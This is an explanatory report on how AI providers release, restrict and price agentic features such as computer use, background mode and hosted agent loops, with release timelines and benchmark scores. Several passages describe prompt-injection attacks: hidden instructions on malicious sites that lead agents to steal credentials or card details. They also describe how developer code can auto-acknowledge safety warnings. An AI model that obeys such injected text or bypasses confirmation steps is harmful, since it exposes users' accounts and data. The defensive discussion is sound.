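# How AI model providers release, restrict and price agentic features

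## What an API provider sells and what turns a model into an agent

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models, run them on servers and sell access to them. They sell some of that access as finished products, such as chat assistants and coding tools, and the rest through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's program send requests to the company's model and receive its output. A provider is a company that runs a frontier model and sells access to it. An application maker is a company or person who builds a product on a provider's model.

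An agent is a model placed in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and continues towards a goal. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge as too high, Claude may stop and ask whether it should look up the employer's policy. Supervision varies widely between tasks. In human-directed use, a person sets or approves each substantial step, while in autonomous use the model takes many steps without a person setting or approving each one. Anthropic warns that autonomy gives agents more room to misread what a user wants, and that attackers can hide instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads.

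Providers decide which features for autonomous work to offer, who gets them, at what price and under what rules. Can those decisions limit autonomous use while leaving human-directed use largely intact, and can providers do this better than application makers? That depends a good deal on what a provider sells, which is simpler than the word "agent" implies.

### Tokens, requests and responses

Providers meter text in tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rate for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Providers can charge different prices for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, intermediate text that the customer does not see in the answer. OpenAI bills these as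 output, so a one-line answer can cost far more than its length suggests.

An API request is a short structured message that names a model, sets a maximum length for the output and carries a list of messages. A sample request in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* contains the message "Hello, Claude" and caps the output at 1,024 tokens. The response contains the text "Hello!", a code for why the model stopped, and the token counts used for billing, which are 12 in and 6 out.

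The model retains nothing from that exchange. Its parameters do not change when it answers, and a basic API does not store the conversation, so the next output can depend only on what the next request contains. Engineers call such an interface stateless. To continue the conversation, the calling program has to save the greeting and the reply and send them again with the new question. In this basic arrangement, that saved history is the chat assistant's memory. Anthropic also lets developers write the model's side of the history themselves instead of using its actual replies.

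Both companies also offer to store the conversation history for the customer. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a conversation until five minutes after its last request. OpenAI can store one indefinitely, but according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, it still bills all the earlier text as input each time, because the model must process all of it to produce the next reply. Each request is also limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens it can involve.

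### The tool loop

A model that only returns text cannot send an email or edit a file. It can return a request for some other program to do so. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe nearly the same procedure, here for a program that has to repair a failing software test:

1. The program sends the goal ("make this test pass") and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description of what it does and the arguments it takes.
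2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request such as "read file" with the file's name as the argument.
3. The program reads the file.
4. The program appends the tool call and the file's contents to the history and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model returns another tool call, perhaps to change a line or run the test, and the program repeats the cycle until a response arrives with no tool call in it.

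This cycle is called the tool loop. According to Anthropic, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software that runs the loop, keeps the history and carries out the tool calls is called the harness.

A person can intervene between steps 2 and 3. A harness can show each tool call to a user and wait for approval, or it can run the call immediately. Anthropic supplies a helper that runs the loop automatically, and its *Tool runner (SDK)* advises developers who want human approval to write the loop by hand instead. The difference between human-directed and autonomous use can therefore be a line or two of code in the harness, on the customer's own machine.

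Long loops are expensive because the API is stateless, so each request must resend the earlier history. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal and tool list take up 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. A five-step run then sends 20,000 input tokens. A fifty-step run sends 1,325,000, about 66 times as many for ten times the steps, even though its last request contains only 51,000. Discounts for cached input, meaning text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse, reduce this difference but don't eliminate it. Long runs therefore cost more per step than short ones, even when the provider isn't trying to discourage them.

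Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, where a single request can set off several rounds of searching before a response comes back. The number of rounds is capped. When the model reaches the cap, the API returns a "paused" response, and the customer's program can send the conversation back to let the work continue. The cap limits each request, but the customer decides how long the whole task runs. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

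### A text-only API is enough

Tool calling looks like a special power that a provider could switch off. Underneath, it is mostly a convention about text. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the model's instructions, in a syntax on which it has trained the model, and bills them as input tokens like any other text. A developer can set up a similar convention without the provider's help. The instructions might read: "To run a command, write it on a line starting with RUN. When the task is complete, write RUN exit." The rest is a short program:

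```
history = instructions + goal
repeat:
    reply   = ask_model(history)      # plain text in, plain text out
    history = history + reply
    command = text after "RUN" in reply
    if command == "exit": stop
    result  = run_on_computer(command)
    history = history + result
```

Nothing here uses a feature called "agent", or even one called "tool". The function `ask_model` is the same request that a chat program makes.

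*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, gives a working agent of about 60 lines, in which switching models means changing one line. Their fuller program, mini-swe-agent, has an agent class of about 100 lines, according to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, its page in the public index of Python software. The program gives the model only one tool, the command line, and does not need the provider's tool-calling interface. With it, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. The maintainers of SWE-bench use the same bare loop to compare models.

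A provider that sells a capable model through a plain text API has already sold most of what a basic agent requires, but additional provider features can still help. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with Anthropic's own tool formats, and reports that the model calls those tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. Some work also needs more than text, such as computer use, in which a model reads screenshots and issues clicks and keystrokes.

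### Weights, service and application

An agent can be controlled at three layers. The lowest is the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model in any harness without asking permission. Providers keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, while developers of open-weight models publish theirs for download.

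The provider's service is the layer above the weights, consisting of the API, customer accounts, billing, monitoring and any tools or loops the provider hosts. At this layer a provider can refuse a request, charge more for it, or change the terms on which a feature works. OpenAI, for instance, now accepts tool calls to its GPT-6 Astra model only through its newer Responses API, not the older interface that many programs had used.

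The application is the top layer, and it usually contains the harness, the tools and any approval screens the user sees. Providers compete at this layer too, as Anthropic does with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how other developers can embed the loop from Claude Code in their own software, with settings for permissions and cost limits. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, similarly separates the roles: one party may train a model, another serve it, another build the software around it and another type the request. Ansari adds that an agent's capability lies in the surrounding software as much as in the model.

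If an application maker limits its product to ten steps, the limit applies only to its own customers, because a competitor can call the same model through the same API without a limit. Users who want longer runs can switch products or write the loop themselves with the same model.

A provider's limit covers every application built on its service, which is the main reason to think providers have more control. The limit does not cover rival providers or open-weight models.

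### Differential technological development

The idea of holding back one use of a technology while sparing another appears in earlier literature on catastrophic risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), argued that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funders, regulators and companies. They propose advancing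 safety technologies, defensive technologies and low-risk substitutes, and they present the approach as one of several ways to think about governing innovation. It works only where someone can foresee a technology's effects and alter its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

Autonomous and human-directed use fit this scheme imperfectly because they are two uses of one product, so a provider cannot fund one without funding the other. Bostrom's paper also listed superintelligence, along with tools that augment human intelligence, among the technologies to hasten, so it did not argue for restraint on AI. Its attention to relative effects still applies, since a measure that slows everything equally has no differential effect.

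In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, to find what the successful ones have in common. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, demand is strong and many parties are involved. A 60-line agent loop has all the features of the failed cases. A frontier model seems easier to restrict in one respect, because it runs in data centres that only a limited number of companies can afford, but demand for it is also strong. One of Sandberg's cases is quite close to a provider's position. A 2006 United States law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Determined gamblers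 found ways round it, but Sandberg judges that it prevented the growth of an online gambling market aimed at Americans. He is less hopeful about restricting general-purpose technologies, which surely include language models, because their effects are hard to predict and usually mixed.

### What counts as a differential lever

A differential lever is a control that reduces autonomous use by a larger share than human-directed use, after accounting for users who switch to substitutes. Switching has to be included because a provider can observe only the drop in use on its own service. If a rule blocks a share *b* of some kind of use, and a share *s* of the blocked use resumes elsewhere, the net cut is *b* × (1 − *s*).

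In a hypothetical case, a provider's rule blocks 60% of autonomous use and, by mistake or as a side effect, 10% of human-directed use. Two thirds of all the blocked use moves to a rival, an open-weight model or a home-made version of the missing feature.

| Illustrative figures, as a share of each kind of use | Autonomous | Human-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the rule | 60% | 10% |
| Resumes elsewhere | 40% | 6.7% |
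| Net cut | 20% | 3.3% |

The rule has a differential effect (20% versus 3.3%), but a much weaker one than would appear from the provider's own records. That provider can also no longer monitor the 40% that moved.

If both groups switch at the same rate, the net cut in autonomous use stays six times as large as the cut in human-directed use. The rates may well differ, because people who run agents are often programmers, who may find it easier to move than an office worker whose employer chose the software. If 95% of the blocked autonomous use resumed elsewhere, and the figure for human-directed use stayed at the hypothetical two thirds used above for both groups, autonomous use would fall by 3% and human-directed use by 3.3%. The rule would then no longer reduce autonomous use more than human-directed use.

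Comparing shares also ignores volume. With 1,000 autonomous tasks and 10,000 human-directed ones, the cuts in the table come to 200 and about 333, so a rule can pass the test and still eliminate more human-directed tasks than autonomous ones. Whether a 20% cut is worthwhile depends on the harm. Bostrom observed that imperfect enforcement may be enough against ozone-destroying chemicals, while a single breach could be fatal with a self-replicating weapon. Likewise, a 20% cut in automated spam is a real gain, but a 20% cut in attempts helps much less when only one needs to succeed.

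### The provider's means of control

Many of the tools for control at the point of use already exist. Ansari counts twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement and finds commercial technology in production for fifteen of them, with the warning that this readiness assumes a cooperative company serving the model and users of no more than moderate skill. A provider that wants to shape autonomous use can do the following:

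- It can withhold a feature such as computer use, or release it to a few customers first.
- It can run the agent loop on its own servers, including after the customer has disconnected, and cap the length of each run.
- It can train the model to stop and ask in ambiguous situations, as Anthropic does with Claude.
- It can publish usage rules that forbid some automated actions or require a person's approval for them.
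- It can monitor traffic for signs of autonomous use and refuse requests or close accounts.
- It can set prices so that long runs cost more than short exchanges.
- It can impose rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a customer may use in a given time.
- It can write subscription terms that keep a flat monthly fee from paying for unattended agents.
- It can reserve certain features for customers whose identity or purpose it has checked.
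- It can keep its strongest models from the general public altogether.

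## Computer use: who got access, and when

Withholding a feature is the most direct of these controls. Computer use is a useful case because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released it within a year of each other, on quite different terms. A provider can also withhold it without taking anything away from people who use ordinary chat, so in theory the restriction mostly affects autonomous use.

### The screenshot cycle

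Computer use runs the same tool loop as a coding agent, except that the harness sends back an image of the screen instead of the contents of a file. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a user asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Claude often requests a screenshot first, and a later action might be a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. The developer's program carries out each action and sends back a new screenshot until Claude stops requesting actions or the program reaches its step limit.

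Claude can choose from 17 actions, including typing, scrolling, dragging and zooming in on small text. According to *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic had to train Claude to count pixels accurately before it could click in the right place. That early model also worked from screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between them.

Newer versions save time by returning several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* cut its longest claims workflow from 32 minutes to 13 with the new tool. But batching makes supervision harder, because a multistep action can finish within a single response. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person's approval to ask for it before each action in the batch.

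For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends having the model write a short program that moves the mouse and presses the keys, which the developer's software then runs. The click-by-click tool still works, but the recommended method needs only an ordinary tool call and images, so OpenAI has little to switch off separately.

In all three companies' APIs, the developer normally supplies the computer that the model operates. Anthropic's sample setup is a Linux desktop with a browser and office software, inside a container that isolates it from the rest of the computer. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can rent a browser or desktop from firms such as Browserbase. As with other tool calls, the model provider can't take back a click after sending it, and it can't see whether anyone is watching the screen.

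By the end of September 2026, two of the companies also hosted the machine that the model controls. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list its computer-use sandboxes as generally available from 9 September. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI added a browser on its own servers to the Agents API on 29 September. The API is in public beta, and OpenAI also runs the agent loop for it. Anthropic has not added computer use to its equivalent service, Claude Managed Agents.

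### Confirmations and safety checks

The API for OpenAI's first computer-use model, which Microsoft also sold through its Azure cloud, can attach a warning to an action. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* lists three checks that can trigger one. The first examines the screenshot for hostile instructions. The other two examine the web address to see whether the site is relevant to the task and whether it is sensitive. If a check triggers a warning, it arrives with the next action, and the program must acknowledge it before the run can continue.

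Microsoft tells developers to hand control to the end user whenever a warning arrives, and to make sure someone is actively watching on sensitive sites. The acknowledgement enforces neither, because it is just a field in the next request. In Microsoft's sample program, one line of code pauses to ask the user whether to proceed, and a developer who deletes it can acknowledge every warning automatically. The two address checks also need the program to supply the address, which is optional.

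Google's system can classify a proposed action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. Google's *Computer use* explains that here too, the developer's code asks the user for confirmation and stops blocked actions. Google scans screenshots for hidden instructions only if the developer turns the scan on.

Anthropic scans screenshots by default. When its classifiers (models that sort content into categories) flag a possible attack, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user. This affects unattended use more than attended use, because pausing to ask delays an attended session by a few seconds but may stall an unattended one. Anthropic acknowledges that the default won't suit every system that runs without a human in the loop, and lets customers opt out if they ask its support staff, so those most affected can avoid the check.

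OpenAI has moved towards letting developers decide when a model needs confirmation before it acts. With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, OpenAI let developers write their own confirmation policies to suit their risk tolerance. It currently asks them to keep users in control of purchases, data transmission and destructive changes, but leaves them to build the approval step.

### The first releases

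Anthropic opened computer use to developers on 22 October 2024 as a public beta, on its own API and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), six companies, including Asana, Canva and DoorDash, had already begun trying it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. The beta had no waiting list or spending threshold. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks, and built classifiers to detect when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. With a US election approaching, it also nudged Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

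OpenAI started with a finished product. On 23 January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on the web, as a research preview for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a plan that cost $200 a month. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) lists a good many restrictions:

- The model asked for confirmation before it placed an order or sent an email.
- It declined banking transactions and some other high-risk tasks.
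- On sensitive sites such as email, Operator required the user to watch.
- OpenAI blocked many gambling and adult sites, along with drug and gun retailers.
- A second model monitored the screen and paused the run if it detected suspicious content.

OpenAI then offered the model in its API as computer-use-preview, in a version dated 11 March 2025. OpenAI sorted API customers into five usage tiers and moved them up automatically as they spent more. According to the model's documentation page, *computer-use-preview*, customers below tier 3 could not use the model. Reaching tier 3 wasn't always enough, since OpenAI described the preview as open to "select developers" in tiers 3 to 5. In *Access to computer-use model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one tier 3 customer said they could find no way to apply, while another, who used OpenAI only sometimes, said they had received access right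 away. Price was not the obstacle, since the model cost $3 per million input tokens, a fifth of the price of OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

Microsoft's written terms for the same model were stricter. Customers had to register and meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, and those who already had access to other restricted models had to apply again. Microsoft last updated its catalogue entry for the model in March 2025, so the two companies released it at about the same time.

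Google was last, releasing a specialised model called Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in public preview on 7 October 2025. Developers could use it through the Gemini API or Google's Vertex AI cloud service. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes open access like Anthropic's, but for a narrower product, built mainly for web browsers and not yet optimised for controlling a whole desktop.

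Of all these terms, Operator's did the most to distinguish between kinds of use. The spending-tier rule limited the number of users but did not separate autonomous from human-directed use. Spending tiers favour customers who send many requests, and those customers are, if anything, more likely to run automated agents than someone trying out an idea. Registration let Microsoft consider who the customer was. Operator's confirmations and watch mode required a person to approve or supervise the agent's actions where a mistake would be serious. OpenAI could insist on this because it ran both the model and the application, but once the same model was in the API, the developer decided whether anyone watched.

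### From preview to general availability

The labels "beta" and "preview" can indicate how firmly a provider has committed to a product, as well as who can use it. OpenAI normally gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it may retire a preview with as little as two weeks' notice, so it can withdraw one quickly if something goes wrong.

OpenAI's computer-use preview had been out for about a year when its replacement, GPT-5.4, arrived in March 2026. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with computer use built in, and the company sold it through the API without the "preview" label. OpenAI then scheduled computer-use-preview to shut down on 23 July 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that relays an email from the company. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced its five usage tiers with three.

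Anthropic's beta lasted much longer. The company's *Claude Platform release notes* date general availability to 19 August 2026 on its own API and the next day on Google Cloud. Developers no longer had to include a beta header, a line in the request that named the trial version. At the same time, Anthropic added batches of actions and made the tool eligible for work covered by HIPAA, the US law on health records. The beta had been open from the start, so general availability changed the product more than access to it.

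Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its main models, on 24 June 2026. The feature launched as a public preview, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes* (2026), a copy of Google's list of changes, although Quiros (2026), in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, presents it as ready for browsers, phones and desktops. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists the model as generally available but marks the computer-use tool "Preview". The hosted sandboxes that Google Cloud made generally available in September are a separate product.

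| Date | Release | Who could use it | Months since first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct 2024 | Anthropic: public beta in the API | Any developer | 0 |
| 23 Jan 2025 | OpenAI: Operator | US subscribers at $200 a month | 3.1 |
| 11 Mar 2025 | OpenAI: computer-use-preview in the API | Selected developers on tiers 3 to 5 | 4.6 |
| Mar 2025 | Microsoft: the same model on Azure | Registered customers who met its criteria | About 5 |
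| 7 Oct 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, public preview | Any developer | 11.5 |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.4, no preview label | API customers generally | About 16 |
| 24 Jun 2026 | Google: built into Gemini 3.5 Flash, public preview | Any developer | 20.1 |
| 19 Aug 2026 | Anthropic: general availability | Any developer | 21.9 |

### What the models could do

The usual benchmark for computer use is OSWorld, in which a model controls a full operating system, such as Ubuntu, Windows or macOS, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The score is the share of tasks the model completes within a set number of steps. In one task OpenAI published, the user has saved the first week's slides from a programming course, and the model has to download the PDFs for the other weeks into the same folder without renaming them. The model may also declare a task infeasible.

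OpenAI's instructions for that task gave the model full authority to act and added, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." The score therefore measures how the model performed unattended, without the confirmation requests that Operator's users saw.

In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone, while the next-best system completed 7.8%. When allowed more steps, Claude completed 22.0%. People generally score about 70 to 75%. OpenAI's model reached 38.1% in January 2025, and its results on everyday errands were very uneven. In ten attempts at each errand, it created a shopping list in a to-do app every time but completed a detailed house search only three times.

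In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the benchmark, passing the human score of 72.4%. One of OpenAI's customers tested the model on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations, and it succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* listed scores of 83.4 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 78.7 for GPT-5.5 and 78.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

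Comparisons over time are rough because the benchmark and the settings have changed. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 64.7% to 74.0% when a new API setting let it see screenshots at their original resolution. Even so, models' scores rose from about a fifth of the human score to above it in under a year and a half.

### The argument for releasing early

Anthropic released computer use when it was still error-prone. As Anthropic recorded the launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. Another time, it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

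Anthropic went ahead anyway, arguing that computer use mostly lets a model apply skills it already has, so the main concerns were present-day harms such as spam and fraud, not catastrophe. It judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use still belonged at level 2 of its AI Safety Levels, which classify models by the safeguards they need. Future models at level 3 or 4 would present catastrophic risks, which computer use might make worse. Anthropic concluded that it was probably better to start dealing with the safety problems while models were still at level 2 than to introduce computer use in a much more dangerous model.

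This works only if a company learns things from wide use that its own tests would miss, and applies them in later releases. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in content the model reads, is a good case for checking this because Anthropic named it as a concern at launch.

Defences against prompt injection have improved. In 2024 Anthropic relied largely on advice to developers. It now trains Claude to resist these attacks and scans screenshots by default. Google trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated attacks and offers businesses an optional safeguard that stops a task when it detects an injection, but Quiros gives no figures for how well either works. OpenAI built an automated attacker that learns from its successes and failures. According to ITPro, the company retrains its agents against the attacks that currently beat them. Some of those attacks unfold over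 hundreds of steps.

None of this has solved prompt injection. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer called it a "frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison on his weblog. Two months later OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers were probably here to stay, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic still warns in its 2026 documentation that Claude will sometimes follow commands in a web page or image even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

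Later releases did use what the companies had learned, but it is harder to establish how much of that came from releasing early. The companies might have learned some of the same lessons through internal testing. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, finds weaknesses internally without exposing any customers. Anthropic's documentation doesn't link its classifiers to anything that happened during the beta.

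Anthropic's prediction about the stakes has held up better. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with computer use, as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework, and deployed it with extra monitoring and access controls. This is close to the situation Anthropic did not want to face unprepared, though OpenAI by then had more than a year of experience with Operator.

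### The case for waiting

OpenAI reportedly held its agent back before Operator's launch because of prompt injection. Landymore relays this account from The Information in *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*. In the account's example, an agent asked to buy something online lands on a malicious site containing instructions to log into the user's email and steal credit card details. Some OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, since Anthropic had acknowledged the danger and then mostly told developers to take precautions.

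The reasoning is that an agent encounters more hostile text than a chatbot because it browses, and can do more damage once an attacker controls it. A company that learns from public use also puts those users at some risk. This reasoning comes from a second-hand report of what unnamed employees thought, but Operator's design is consistent with it. OpenAI launched it with confirmations, compulsory supervision on sensitive sites and a separate monitor for prompt injection. In an early internal test, OpenAI's model recognised all but one of the injection attempts. A single miss is more serious for an agent that has the user's inbox open than for a spam filter.

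Waiting for a full solution would have meant waiting indefinitely, given what OpenAI said at the end of 2025. A delay of a few months could allow time for more supervision at launch, and Operator did launch with more than Anthropic's beta had. The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, though, because it was selling an API, and OpenAI also left supervision to developers when it sold one.

### How long one provider's restraint could have lasted

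If Anthropic had withheld computer use in October 2024 and its rivals had still released theirs when they did, an American willing to pay $200 a month would have waited about three months for Operator. Some developers with large enough accounts would have waited four and a half months for OpenAI's API. Other API developers would have waited eleven and a half months for Google's preview. Anthropic alone could therefore have delayed the official feature by three months to a year, depending on the customer.

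The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic's launch may have led its rivals to release sooner. I doubt it sped up Operator much, since OpenAI was among the first companies to work on computer-use systems.

 

The figure could also be lower, because it counts only features that providers sold under this name, and a developer could build a rougher version from an ordinary model that accepts images.

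OpenAI's delay shows that holding back a feature achieves little once a rival has released it. Between October 2024 and January 2025, any developer waiting for OpenAI's model could open an Anthropic account and use Claude instead. Claude was weaker, completing 22% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 38% for OpenAI's model in January. If OpenAI's model was already that good in October, the delay denied those developers the 16-point improvement.

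## Background execution and agent loops run by the provider

Computer use widens the range of things an agent can do, while background execution and hosted loops let an agent keep working when none of the customer's computers are connected to it. A provider could withhold these features too, but a developer could use a rented server to do much of the same work.

### Background mode

An ordinary API request keeps a connection open until the response is complete. If the connection closes early, OpenAI cancels the response. Reasoning models can spend several minutes on a hard problem, so a timeout or a lost signal can waste a lot of work. Background mode, as OpenAI describes it, avoids this:

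1. The program sends a normal request with one extra setting, `background: true`. In OpenAI's example, the request is for a very long novel about otters in space.
2. The server returns an identifier and a status, such as "queued".
3. The model works on OpenAI's servers, and the program can disconnect.
4. The program uses the identifier to ask for the status every few seconds, which programmers call polling. It continues while the status is "queued" or "in progress".
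5. When the status changes to a final one, the program collects the output. It can also cancel the run before then.

A program can also receive the text as the model writes it. If the connection drops, the program can reconnect and resume from the last numbered piece it received.

OpenAI stores the response data on disk for roughly ten minutes so that the program can collect it. The model can work for longer than that, and one of OpenAI's code samples allows thirty minutes for the novel. But even brief storage conflicts with zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no prompts or responses once it has answered. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Background mode* warned that the feature broke this guarantee, although OpenAI still accepted background requests from customers with zero data retention. OpenAI now runs those customers' requests with longer-term storage turned off, leaving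 only the ten-minute copy. The restriction was about privacy, and OpenAI did not present it as a limit on autonomous work.

A developer with a server and a job queue, a list of tasks that worker programs take up in turn, can already let a user close their laptop while a task runs. But if the queue's connection to OpenAI breaks during a response, the response is lost and the queue has to send the request again. Background mode prevents this, but only for one response at a time, so a long run with tool calls on the customer's machine still needs a harness to connect the responses. Background mode can also help someone waiting for a single difficult answer, so withdrawing it would affect human-directed use too.

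### Research agents sold through APIs

Google sells a complete agent for research, called Deep Research, which plans a task, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Schmid's *Getting Started with Gemini Deep Research API* uses a preview version labelled December 2025. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* lists versions labelled April 2026, which are still previews. Developers can use the agent through the Gemini API and pay for the tokens and tools each task uses.

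Google requires this agent to run in the background and store its results. It caps research at 60 minutes, without giving a reason, and expects most tasks to finish within 20. A typical request might use about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens, and the more thorough version might use up to 160 searches and 900,000 tokens.

Google also offers an optional "collaborative planning" setting, which makes the agent first return a research plan that the user can revise before approving. The setting is off by default, although Google recommends it for complex questions. Developers can't add their own function-calling tools, but they can connect the agent to tools on remote servers. Google urges caution when giving the agent both sensitive internal data and web access, because the data could leak.

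The guide *How to Use the Gemini Deep Research API in Production* says the system will feel familiar to developers who have used a job queue. The new part is the agent, which Schmid notes Google offers only through its Interactions API, not through the standard call for generating text. A developer could build a similar research loop from an ordinary model and a search tool, but couldn't run Google's agent on a private server.

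### Hosting the whole loop

Anthropic and OpenAI now host general-purpose agents as well. Anthropic launched Managed Agents as a public beta in April 2026. According to the *Claude Managed Agents overview*, every API account has access by default, and the service works with all Claude models. A developer chooses the model, instructions and tools, then opens a session and gives Claude a task. Claude can work for minutes or hours in a sandbox (an isolated environment), where it can run commands, edit files and browse the web. The developer's program can send new instructions during the run or interrupt it.

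OpenAI's equivalent, the Agents API, opened to all developers on 10 September 2026. It uses the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes infrastructure that keeps agents running reliably for days. The sandbox can run on OpenAI's servers, with a partner such as Cloudflare, or on the customer's own machines, but OpenAI always runs the harness.

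Neither company's overview lists a maximum session length or number of steps. OpenAI had first released computer use in its API to a small group of trusted customers, but neither company did that here. Anthropic requires customers to request access to two parts of Managed Agents. One connects agents to tools on a private network, and the other, called "dreaming", is meant to help agents improve from one session to the next. Anthropic calls both research previews and gives no safety reason for restricting them, so the restriction seems to have more to do with the features being unfinished than with concern about autonomy.

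Anthropic's first design for its hosted agent loop put the harness, the session's history and the sandbox in a single container, according to its *Scaling Managed Agents*. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then separated the three parts. The history now sits in a log outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event. If the sandbox fails, Claude receives an error and can request a new sandbox.

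The separation also made the service more secure. In the first design, code Claude wrote ran alongside the customer's credentials, so an attacker using prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its environment. With the stolen credentials, the attacker could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic now keeps credentials where code in the sandbox can't reach them.

### Memory, long histories and teams of agents

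When a long session nears the limit of the model's context window, OpenAI's harness replaces earlier parts of the history with a summary. This is called compaction, and it lets a task run for longer than the window would otherwise allow. A provider can offer compaction without hosting the agent loop. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists it among the features of the company's ordinary Messages API.

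Compaction can also discard something the model needs later. Managed Agents keeps the full session log, so the harness can reread earlier events. A developer can keep a similar log but has to build the software to search it.

Memory carries information from one session to another. Anthropic added it to Managed Agents as a public beta on 23 April 2026, according to *Claude Managed Agents*, a guide on Read the Docs. The Messages API also has a memory tool, but the customer stores that tool's information and decides how long to keep it.

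A team of agents can also handle large jobs. One agent divides up the work and passes pieces to others, each with its own context window. Customers had to request access to this feature when Managed Agents launched, but Anthropic opened it to everyone in the beta about a month later, on 6 May. OpenAI included teams in the Agents API from the start and lets the developer set how many subagents can work at once. Developers can also run several loops in parallel on their own servers, but someone has to write the code that coordinates them.

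### Scheduled runs

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic added scheduled deployments to Managed Agents, which start a session at set times without anyone sending a request. Anthropic presents this as a way to avoid managing one's own scheduler, in a release note quoted in Kno2gether's *Run a Scheduled Claude Agent With Zero Infrastructure*. Browserbase, a customer described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, uses scheduled deployments to periodically check a public catalogue of browser skills.

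Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* lets customers set times to the minute and create up to 1,000 schedules per organisation, or more if they ask support. The schedules use the format of cron, a standard Unix tool for timed jobs, so any developer with a server could already schedule jobs this way.

The feature matters more to people who don't run servers. Subscribers to Claude Code can set up routines, which run on a schedule, when another program calls them, or in response to events on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* labels them a research preview and says they keep working when the user's laptop is closed. The main drawback of running in Anthropic's cloud, which the company lists in a comparison of scheduling options, is that the agent can't reach files on the user's own machine.

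### Convenience, cost and task length

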